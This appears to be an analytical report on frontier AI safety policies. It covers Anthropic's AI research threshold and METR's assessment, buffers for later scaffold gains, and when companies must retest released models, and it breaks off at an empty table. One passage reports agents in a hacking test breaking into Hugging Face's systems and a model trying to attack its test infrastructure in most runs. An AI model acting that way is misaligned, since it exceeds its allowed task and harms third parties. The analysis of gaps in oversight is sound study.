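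METR's criticism seems fair. In the policy's own example, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth in a year and a factor of 2 means 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. "Less than two" accurately described the estimate, but it gave readers the impression that the company was safely below the threshold.

METR published its own estimate on the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

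The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

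METR's figure of 1.9 does not show that Anthropic only just missed the threshold of 2, because METR compared the recent pace only with the earlier one. Both versions of the policy also require a comparison with what the pace would be now without AI. As a rough calculation, if the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the speed-up is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that, or 0.72, the pace without AI would now be 1.18. The ratio is then 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6.

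The real ratio could be higher. The calculation assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025, although it gave some, and the 80 percent is a guess. Still, on these figures Anthropic's July revision did not change the result, because both comparisons are below 2. The one it added gives 1.9, and the existing one, which is harder to get to 2, gives 1.6.

The threshold also doesn't specify whether "the pace of AI progress" means the progress of Anthropic's models or everyone's. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, much further below a threshold of 2. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

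Outsiders can't resolve any of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. But on 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share offering, it disclosed that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

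Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because they concern different ways of meeting the threshold. The card is about one model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic did not think was close to replacing all its researchers. In observations from September, METR (2026) had similarly thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. The filing is about the pace of progress across models, and since April the policy had allowed Anthropic to count a doubling it only expected.

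A good reason to count expected progress is that a trend in test scores appears only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the trend will strengthen its safeguards too late. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Anthropic cautiously used the word "expect" to declare a threshold met sooner than the observed figures required. But the same word lets a company with more optimistic forecasts declare a threshold unmet, and no outsider could show that it was wrong.

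The determination also leaves it unclear whether some of Anthropic's obligations apply. Some, such as having an outsider review a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply when a report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming any model that had crossed it. In the same filing, it deleted a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 counts as highly capable. Anthropic said it was still working out the implications.

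Some observers thought Anthropic was late to announce that it had reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quoted her with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) and was surprised that so many others were surprised. His review of the Mythos 5.2 card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), discusses this part of the card under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The heading is too harsh if it means that the card was false, but someone who read only the card would have believed that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, one day before the company announced that it had.

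### Exact thresholds

The obvious remedy for this ambiguity is a numerical threshold that anyone can check. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, set one in its 2024 policy. If its models solved more than 50 percent of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming puzzles, Magic would introduce a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before developing the models much further.

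An outsider with access to the model could check in an afternoon whether it meets Magic's threshold of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench. But the threshold has become less useful. LiveCodeBench's maintainers keep adding new problems, so 50 percent on one edition isn't equivalent to 50 percent on another, and today's best models are far beyond what Magic was guarding against. The score is also a poor measure of ability in biology, because a company could tune a model for laboratory work without changing its programming score.

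Even when the test is fixed, people can disagree about elicitation, such as whether the model may run its code before submitting it and how many attempts it gets. A model that solves 30 percent of the problems on its first attempt may solve well over half in ten attempts, so whether it crosses Magic's 50 percent threshold could depend on the number of attempts allowed, which the percentage alone doesn't specify.

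Anthropic ran into a different difficulty with exact tests, because naming them in advance made them harder to improve. Its first policy named particular tasks for measuring how well a model could work unaided. Staff instead used other tasks that they thought gave a stronger assessment, and Anthropic later listed this among the cases where it might have broken the letter of its policy.

The training measure known as loss would avoid many of these problems. It records how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, the loss is

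L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. At one in eight, the loss would be about 2.1. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers train models with more compute, so they can forecast it in advance, and measuring it takes no skill at prompting. This is why Anthropic suggested in 2023 that developers could use it to track effective compute.

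Loss, however, does not change when better prompts or scaffolding improve a model's results. GPT-4 Turbo had the same loss with Meta's prompt as with Naptime. A company could sensibly use loss to decide when to test a newly trained model, but a loss threshold would never lead it to reconsider a model whose weights had not changed.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so two models can have the same loss even if one has learned more virology and the other more law. Much of a model's ability now comes from later training on tasks such as programming, which does not necessarily make it better at predicting ordinary text.

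The choice of measure affects the AI research threshold too. Anthropic's example of 9-fold and 81-fold growth uses effective compute, but the threshold concerns "aggregate capabilities", which METR estimated from test scores. If Anthropic tracked effective compute through loss, a scaffold that made every model much better at research would not change the measurement until it had helped to train a new model. It could raise test scores immediately if the testers used it.

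Even a threshold with a precise number can be hard to apply. For "double the rate of progress", METR's confidence interval ran from below double (1.5) to above it (2.8), so whether the threshold has been met remains a matter of judgement. More tests may not help much, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

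### Broad thresholds and who interprets them

Most companies have moved towards broad descriptions. When Anthropic dropped its predefined tests in October 2024, it argued that these tests might miss new risks or be far too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. By version 3.4, the company had extended the argument to safeguards and found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

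SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on how they manage risk, called the 2024 revision a step backwards. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds with qualitative descriptions, so the public had to trust the company to interpret them well. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained in 2025 that they often published high scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and then concluded that the model was safe, without explaining what score would have changed their conclusion.

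The history of the AI research threshold gives these critics considerable support. In 2026 Anthropic replaced the threshold once and revised it twice, and each time the company itself decided what the threshold had meant. When a model came close to the entry-level test, Anthropic had to rely on a small survey of its own employees. It made the July revision a week before it assessed its models for the August report. None of this shows bad faith, and the calculation above suggests that the July change did not alter the outcome. But people outside the company could not have checked this without METR's access, or at least its figures.

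Anthropic's reply is stronger than its critics usually allow. Its early, exact threshold for models that could copy themselves would have required ASL-3 safeguards for abilities that it later judged not to need them. A policy is not obviously safer if it makes security staff work on the wrong danger. The broad wording has also caught things that a fixed test would have missed. In November, Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met although no benchmark score required it to, and on the observed figures it could have waited.

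Anthropic also publishes more of its reasoning than it used to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports at first, because Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. Such disclosure helps much less when the figures that would decide the matter are in the private version of a report, as they were in August.

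A broad phrase such as "significantly help" can cover a gain from any later scaffold, whoever built it, but only if somebody at the company examines the scaffold and asks whether the model now meets the description. Magic's staff could at least use its benchmark to know when to start looking. A company can combine the two approaches, using an exact measure that is easy to run to prompt a closer look and a broad description to decide the result. OpenAI does something similar with its indicative thresholds, which can lead to a deeper investigation without settling a model's level. Anthropic has said it may make sense to add thresholds for AI research that models would reach earlier, or that are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards attached, but as of version 3.4 it had not added any.

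## Safety buffers for later improvement

A company can't rerun its tests every time somebody publishes a new scaffold, but it can allow for later improvement when it first tests a model. It does this by clearing the model only if the model's tested ability, plus the gain the company expects before the next test, stays below the threshold. The gap it keeps between the tested ability and the threshold is called a safety buffer.

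### A worked example

Suppose a company sets a threshold of 60 percent on a suite of hacking tasks, and a model scores 35 percent. The company plans to test the model again in six months and expects better scaffolds and prompts to add 15 points by then. That would bring the score to 50 percent, still below the threshold, so the company clears the model.

The gain could be larger than expected. Suppose gains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points. To reach the threshold, the model has to gain 25 points, which is one standard deviation more than the company expects. The chance of this is

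P(gain ≥ 25) = P(Z ≥ (25 − 15)/10) = P(Z ≥ 1) ≈ 0.16

where Z is a standard normal variable. So the company has cleared a model that has about a 16 percent chance of crossing the threshold before the next test.

If the company waits a year instead, the expected gain doubles to 30 points, more than the 25 points needed to cross the threshold. If the gains in the two half-years are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 points. The chance of crossing is then P(Z ≥ −0.35), or about 64 percent.

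The company could also choose the risk it will accept and calculate the highest score it can clear. To keep the chance of crossing at 5 percent, it needs a buffer equal to the expected gain plus 1.645 standard deviations. For six months, the highest score it can clear is 60 − 15 − 16.5, or about 28 percent. For a year, it is 60 − 30 − 23.3, or less than 7 percent. A company that tests rarely would need so large a buffer that it could clear very few useful models.

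### Jumps and other complications

The example treats the score of 35 percent as exact. On a suite of 100 tasks, that score has a standard error of almost 5 points, and accounting for this error raises the six-month risk from 16 to 18 percent.

The company could base its forecast on the gains it records by retesting an older model every six months with the latest scaffolds. But if the average gain of 15 and the standard deviation of 10 came from only four such results, both would be uncertain, and the risk would be about 22 percent even if the test score were exact.

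Progress in one half-year may also carry over into the next, so the two may not be independent. This makes little difference, because even if the second half-year exactly repeated the first, the risk over the year would be 60 percent instead of 64.

The assumption of a bell curve matters more, because real gains may come in jumps. Naptime took the top score on one set of hacking tasks from near zero to perfect, while METR's improvements to its own agents added far less. Suppose that in four half-years out of five the model gains 10 points, and in the fifth somebody finds a much better scaffold and it gains 35. The average is still 15 points and the standard deviation is still 10, but the risk over six months is different:

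| How gains arrive | Model scores 35% | Model scores 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 16% | 4% |
| Usually 10 points, sometimes 35 | 20% | 20% |

If gains follow a bell curve, clearing only models that score 28 percent or less removes most of the risk. If gains come in jumps, this limit doesn't reduce the risk, because a gain of 35 points takes a model over the threshold whether it starts at 28 or 35 percent. The company would have to require a score below 25 percent. Over a whole year, however, the model that scores 35 percent has only a 36 percent chance of crossing if gains come in jumps, compared with 64 percent under the bell curve. The average gain and its standard deviation are therefore not enough to choose a buffer.

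### The buffers companies have used

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical buffer. Anthropic aimed to design its warning tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute it would need to reach the abilities Anthropic was worried about. It also promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute (6 ÷ 4) to reach the dangerous level. This left some room to continue training while staff ran the tests.

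The buffer was mainly meant to keep training from overshooting a threshold. Once training had finished, the full factor of six could absorb gains from new scaffolds and prompts. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, the buffer might have covered the gain from one typical new technique, but not from two combined or from one of the best.

Anthropic counted cheap enhancements it already knew about as part of a model's ability, so the buffer had to cover only techniques it did not know about when it ran the tests. A model qualified as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous abilities immediately or could gain them through post-training techniques that cost less than 1 percent of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit was $1 million. Anthropic also expected that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer because of the pace at which people develop new elicitation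 techniques.

A year later, in a review of its compliance with the policy, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It said existing techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it might need quantitative predictions later.

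The argument from smooth improvement with scale is reasonable for the next model, which will have had more training, but much weaker for a finished model, whose scores can rise suddenly when someone builds a better scaffold. A safety framework that METR has published for developers below the frontier has the same limitation. A developer using it sets deliberately low thresholds and forecasts how much training compute would take a model past them. The forecast helps the developer plan its next training run, but doesn't show how much other people will improve a model it has already trained.

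By version 2.2, Anthropic had replaced the number with a description. To keep a model under ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A technique counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

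Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent with eight hours of chip time, which would clearly count as widely accessible, while a method that depended on another AI company's unpublished research would not. Many cases in between are unclear because Anthropic didn't specify a budget. For example, a team that spends $100,000 on computing time may or may not count as moderately resourced. A technique can also suddenly become widely accessible if someone who needed expensive infrastructure to develop it publishes a version that doesn't require that infrastructure.

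The word "surprising" is a bigger weakness, because a company that expects less progress will be surprised by more of it and can therefore clear more models. In the example with jumps, the company might well call a gain of 35 points surprising, even though it happens in one half-year out of five.

Anthropic also left a safety margin in case someone modified the model through one of its fine-tuning products, or stole it in the months after testing and then improved it. It acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. It hoped to improve its informal forecasts enough to rely on them for judgements about risk, which implies that it could not yet do so.

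If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. This restricted Anthropic's own training, but not what customers or thieves might do with a finished model.

Google DeepMind builds its buffer into the alert thresholds for its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). If the 60 percent in the worked example were a CCL, the company could set the alert at 28 percent. It can base an alert threshold on expert assessments and other information as well as test scores. It says it may test more often or move alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate".

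Google DeepMind does not say how large the buffer is or how it would tell that the buffer had become inadequate. The buffer has to last until the next full assessment, but the company ties later assessments to new model versions with materially greater abilities and sets no date for reassessing a model that stays the same. Without a date, nobody can work out how much gain to expect.

Google DeepMind explains why some risks need a larger buffer than others. It says its tests for dangerous abilities have to be conservative because other people may put far more effort into eliciting those abilities than it puts into testing for them. But it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to automate AI research, so for that threshold it can partly rely on how much AI is speeding up its own work. This distinction is sensible as long as the model stays inside the company, but less convincing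 if a rival with similar resources steals the weights.

### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI produced the most systematic comparison of how companies allow for later gains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score was 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, depending on how fully the framework addressed the criterion. One or two researchers proposed the scores, and two more checked them for consistency.

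To do well on the criterion for post-training enhancements, a company has to explain how it includes them in its tests or how large a margin it leaves for later ones. It should justify the margin with forecasts based on the pace of earlier enhancements, and take into account that reasoning models often improve with more inference compute.

The table shows the scores on this criterion and two related ones. "Elicitation" covers whether testers try as hard as a real attacker would, and "frequency" whether the company commits to regular tests.

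| Company | Elicitation | Frequency | Later enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

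A company that makes no promise to test regularly needs a larger buffer, because more can happen between tests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make no such promise, yet each scored only 25 percent on later enhancements. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests frequently but states no allowance for what happens between tests. That approach is easier to defend if the tests are good, but Naver scored zero on elicitation.

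Anthropic and Microsoft received the two highest scores, but neither score reflects a buffer of a stated size. Anthropic earned its 50 percent by taking widely accessible enhancements into account, and Microsoft earned its score mostly by promising to repeat its tests at least every six months.

Google DeepMind's score of 25 percent means that its framework partly addressed the matter but gave few details. Stelling and colleagues thought the company's "safety buffer" was probably an allowance for later enhancements, though this was not clear from the framework. They also credited the framework for instructing staff to consider "capability improvements after the risk assessment" when arguing that a release is safe. They wanted to know which enhancements the company had considered, how it had forecast them and what it assumed about inference compute.

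They were scoring the September 2025 framework. The current version, which Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates to 17 April 2026, adds inference compute to the aids the company tries to give a model during tests. This partly addresses the last point, but the company still gives no figure for the buffer.

The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. OpenAI might leave a generous margin in private, and Anthropic's forecasts might be poor, but neither would affect the scores. The scores also depend on judgement, so the difference between 25 and 50 percent isn't precise. For Anthropic, they apply to version 2.2 of its policy, not to its replacement.

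The overall scores, which range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, barely reflect how well a company allows for later gains. The study's criterion on enhancements makes up 0.75 percent of the total (15 percent of 40 percent of 50 percent of 25 percent), so a company that went from 0 to 100 on it would raise its overall score by less than one point.

### When a buffer stops working

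A buffer depends on a forecast of how much the model's score will improve, so a company should stop relying on it once the observed gain exceeds the expected one. Suppose that three months after the test in the worked example, someone publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score from 35 to 55 percent. That is a larger gain in three months than the company expected in six. The model is still 5 points below the threshold, but another three months at the expected pace would add 7.5. The risk of crossing the threshold before the next test has risen from 16 to about 64 percent, so the company has good reason to test early.

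A company must notice a new scaffold before it can respond to it. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies on whether they watch for changes outside the model, such as better scaffolding or cheaper elicitation. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less, and Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 percent.

A buffer is also of little use for a model whose weights are public. When a company runs a model on its own servers, the buffer has to last only until the next test, when the company can add safeguards if needed. It can't recall public weights, so the buffer has to last as long as people might use the model. In the worked example, the expected score reaches 60 percent after ten months. After two years the expected gain is 60 points, so even a model that started at zero would have about an even chance of crossing the threshold. Gains would probably slow as people turned to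 newer models, but the company would have to guess by how much before releasing the weights. Theft raises the same problem because a thief can keep a copy for years, whereas the headroom in Anthropic's version 2.2 covered the months after testing.

Percentage points can also mislead, because the same improvement changes a score much less near the top or bottom of a scale. Suppose all the tasks in a suite are equally hard, and a new scaffold multiplies the odds of success by 1.86. A model that scored 35 percent rises to 50, but one that scored 90 percent rises only to about 94. A company seeing only the second result might conclude that scaffolds no longer add much, when the score was just too close to 100 percent to rise further by much. If it used that figure to forecast progress on harder tasks, its buffer would be too small.

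Low scores are just as misleading, and this is easier to overlook. The same scaffold raises a model's score from 5 percent to only about 9 percent, so a model can improve several times over before its score looks worrying. A score of zero is even less informative, because the model may be far from solving the tasks or may be failing each one at the last step.

Testers can avoid both problems by choosing tasks on which the model scores somewhere in the middle. As models improve, testers have to keep replacing the tasks, and each time they lose the record of past gains they need for the next forecast. If the company has kept its older models, testers can rebuild the record by running them on the new tasks with both old and new scaffolds.

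## When company policies require a new assessment

A safety buffer has to last until the next test, so how large it should be depends on what makes a company test again. A reassessment trigger is a condition that obliges a developer to retest a model or reconsider its level. Companies use dates, increases in training compute, particular events and the judgement of a named officer or committee as triggers. These work about equally well for a new model, but their effectiveness varies much more for a released model whose weights stay the same while other people build better software around it.

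### Dates, compute, events and discretion

A calendar trigger works even if nobody has noticed a change. A company that tests every six months with the latest scaffolds will pick up many small improvements, none of which would have seemed worth a test by itself. The drawback is delay, because if new scaffolds are equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait for the next test is three months, and the test itself takes weeks.

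A compute trigger prompts a new assessment for large training runs, sometimes before they finish, but not for new scaffolds. For example, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, before anyone builds a scaffold around the finished model.

An event trigger can be the fastest kind of trigger, but it covers only the events a company lists, and somebody has to notice when they happen. Most listed events are the company's own actions, such as launching a model, adding a feature or releasing weights. An outsider posting a scaffold online usually does not trigger a new assessment.

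An officer with discretion to order a new assessment can respond to any development, including those that nobody imagined when the company wrote its policy. But the officer doesn't have to order one, and people outside the company can't tell whether the officer considered a new scaffold and dismissed it or never heard of it. The officer also works for the company that would bear the burden of a higher capability level.

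### The 2023 rule on under-elicited models

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to test for the next safety level's abilities both after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The three-month tests were meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. But both promises applied "during model training and fine-tuning", so they might not have covered a model that was no longer being trained. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had defined the interval ambiguously.

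A separate rule covered deployed models. If it became apparent that testers had under-elicited a deployed model and that it could pass the tests for the next level, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers. Staff would then check existing deployments for risks serious enough to count as a safety emergency. If they found one, the company would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Afterwards it would write a detailed post-mortem and change the policy to prevent a repeat.

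The halt is the most direct response to new elicitation in any of Anthropic's policies. The finding alone was enough to require it, no matter who discovered the ability, and no committee had to raise the model's level first. The halt also came early, because Anthropic had designed the tests to trigger some way below the dangerous level. The company therefore expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether.

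The word "under-elicited" suggests that the original testers made a mistake, so it is unclear whether the rule covered techniques invented later. The policy's definition of an ASL-3 model supports a broad reading. Anthropic judged a model by the best elicitation techniques it knew of "at the time", expressly including scaffolding. On that definition, a scaffold that appears four months after a test counts towards the model's capability once Anthropic learns of it. The rule therefore probably did cover outside improvements, although a company reluctant to halt sales could have argued that its tests were adequate when it ran them.

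The rule had other weaknesses. Anthropic set no deadline for deciding that something was "apparent". An attacker who already had an account would have kept it at least until staff finished checking existing customers. And because halting sales is expensive, staff would have had a strong motive to question the new result. Their doubts would sometimes have been justified, since the same part of the policy let Anthropic replace a warning test that proved too cautious.

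### From three months to six

Anthropic rewrote these triggers in October 2024, keeping the fourfold increase in effective compute but lengthening the calendar interval. It now required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, and a footnote gave better prompting and agent scaffolding as examples. Version 2.2 applied this to existing models as well as new ones. It also let the Responsible Scaling Officer call for a full assessment at any time.

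Anthropic counted six months' worth of methods in calendar time because it had no way to estimate how much the methods had added. Six months without any useful discoveries therefore counted the same as six months in which somebody built the equivalent of Naptime.

Anthropic lengthened the interval to improve the quality of the tests. According to the policy's changelog, teams on the three-month schedule had to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic said on its policy page that it wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

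The worked example from the previous section shows how this could be true. The model there had a 16 percent chance of crossing its threshold within six months. Over three months, the expected gain falls from 15 points to 7.5, and the standard deviation from 10 points to 10 ÷ √2, or about 7.1. The model still needs 25 points, so the chance of crossing falls to

P(Z ≥ (25 − 7.5)/7.1) ≈ P(Z ≥ 2.5) ≈ 0.01

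On these figures, testing twice as often is far safer, but rushing the tests could remove nearly all of that benefit. Suppose hurried testers miss 10 points of ability, so a model they score at 35 percent could really reach 45. The model then needs only 15 more points to cross the threshold, and its chance of doing so within three months is P(Z ≥ 1.06), or about 14 percent.

Anthropic's argument therefore holds if the extra time recovers something like 10 points. It may well do so when testers have to build a new scaffold or train a model to use unfamiliar tools. The argument is weaker for the gaps Anthropic disclosed, since asking a model to reason step by step and keeping the best of several answers don't take an additional three months. A company could also run a short check with new scaffolds every few weeks and a thorough assessment twice a year. Version 2.2 included a short check, the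 preliminary assessment, but it measured effective compute and so was unlikely to detect the effect of a new scaffold.

In that check, Anthropic asked whether a model was notably more capable than "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment", which leaves it unclear when older models were due for reassessment. If Anthropic fully tested one model in January and a stronger one in April, the January model might have been due for another assessment in July, or the April test might have reset the deadline for both. Testing only the stronger model is a sensible way to save effort if it stays below the threshold with every new scaffold, because the older model probably would too. But scaffolds don't suit all models equally. METR's Triframe, for example, seemed to help GPT-5 and hold back Claude Opus 4.5.

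Version 2.2 no longer had the rule on under-elicited models. If Anthropic determined that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and could not put them in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. That determination came at the end of a full assessment, which ideally took about a month, so a new result no longer affected sales automatically. The changelog's list of the most notable changes of October 2024 does not include the removal of this rule.

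### What Risk Reports require for a released model

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite replaced the schedule for testing models with a schedule for publishing Risk Reports, which the company issues every three to six months. Under the latest version, 3.4, each report covers the models publicly deployed on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

This sets a schedule for revisiting older models, but it requires Anthropic to report on each model, not necessarily to test it again. Anthropic can analyse similar models together, and nothing in the policy prevents it from relying on last year's test results if it still finds them convincing. It does promise to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and it gives capability tests as an example.

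New elicitation of an existing model does not directly trigger any clause in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports in two situations. One is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. A model that customers already use does not meet this condition, however much a new scaffold improves it, because Anthropic is not deploying anything.

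The other situation comes closer to covering improved scaffolds. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The wording might apply if its staff put a released model into a much better scaffold and used it for their own research, even though the weights were old. But this duty covers only the risks from misaligned AI and automated research, not those from weapons, where an outsider's scaffold is perhaps most worrying.

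Anthropic's continuing work on jailbreaks may reveal that a safeguard has failed, but not necessarily that the model behind it can now do more.

Another gap in the policy is that Risk Reports can omit a model Anthropic has withdrawn from sale, since they only have to cover publicly deployed models and some internal ones. That makes sense if the weights are secure, but if somebody has stolen them, people can keep improving the model after the last report that covers it.

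Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explicitly allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to call for a full assessment, and version 3.4 has no equivalent sentence. The officer still approves development and deployment decisions, and Anthropic says it remains free to be more cautious than the policy requires. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but it cannot order a new assessment.

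In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new schedule serves that aim because outsiders can see whether a report has come out on time, whereas they could never see whether an internal test had been done on time. But version 3.0 also removed the commitment to pause, a loss that at first troubled Williams and Freund in their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The loss matters for reassessment too, because a new finding about an old model now leads mainly to a published argument instead of the prescribed set of safeguards it led to under version 2.2.

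### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI relies on events and discretion. Its April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. It gives four examples:

- a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agentic system, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier of capability
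- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features
- a minor update or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one) that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

Under the second and third examples, OpenAI has to assess the result if it builds an old model into a much stronger agent. But the list covers only OpenAI's own actions. When an outsider builds the same agent through OpenAI's public interface, there is no new or updated deployment to assess. The Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases, so it could decide that the framework applies anyway.

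In a different passage, OpenAI says that it monitors changes in elicitation techniques and will "reassess our evaluations as needed". This could mean that it will retest released models when better techniques appear, or only that it will improve the tests it gives to the next model. OpenAI names no interval under either reading, and "as needed" leaves the decision to the company.

New evidence has a clearer effect once OpenAI has accepted it. If a system covered by the framework appears likely to cross a threshold, staff must start work on safeguards, even before a formal decision. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it must check the evidence and review whether they are sufficient. This second requirement is of little use for a model that OpenAI has placed below High, because it may have no special safeguards to review. The advisory group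 can also handle a report urgently if the company's understanding of a model's safety changes, but nobody is required to use this fast track.

OpenAI promised to review the framework itself at least once a year, and the framework sets no other fixed interval. The review might change a threshold, but it does not require anyone to retest a model.

OpenAI sets a firm deadline for responding to some security alerts, but the framework has no comparable deadline for deciding whether a released model still belongs at its level. In August 2026, the company described a new system for monitoring what its models do during training and testing. When the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

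OpenAI sometimes retests older models without any clear obligation to do so. After agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a new test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The test measured behavior rather than capability, but it shows how an unexpected event can produce new evidence about a model that the company has already assigned a capability level.

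### Whether OpenAI has published its new framework

On 18 August 2026, the day Axios reported the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made a less specific announcement. It said the framework would "evolve" to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect the environments in which future models operate. It gave no publication date for the revised framework and did not mention models that improve after release. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework's definition.

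No new version appears to have come out by early December. The closest document is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which covers research sandboxes, monitoring of internal use, protections for released models, and incident handling. That is much of what the August announcement promised to cover, but OpenAI presents the page as an explanation of how it manages risk, not as a replacement for the framework.

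OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. When it announced the document in May, before the rewrite, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. So the April 2025 text is still the best guide to what OpenAI has voluntarily promised to do about an older model.

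### A score of 62 percent

In the earlier example, the developer tests its model in month 0, when it scores 35 percent against a threshold of 60, and releases it. In month 4 an outsider publishes a scaffold with which the model scores 62 percent. In this version of the example, the tasks measure an ability that the developer's policy covers. (For Anthropic they could not be hacking tasks, since neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 of its policy has a threshold for cyberattacks.) The developer has not carried out another full assessment or changed the model since month 0.

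The table shows what each policy would require of its developer. The entries for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI are based on the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, and the Google DeepMind entry is based on the April 2026 version of its framework.

| Policy | What the developer must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
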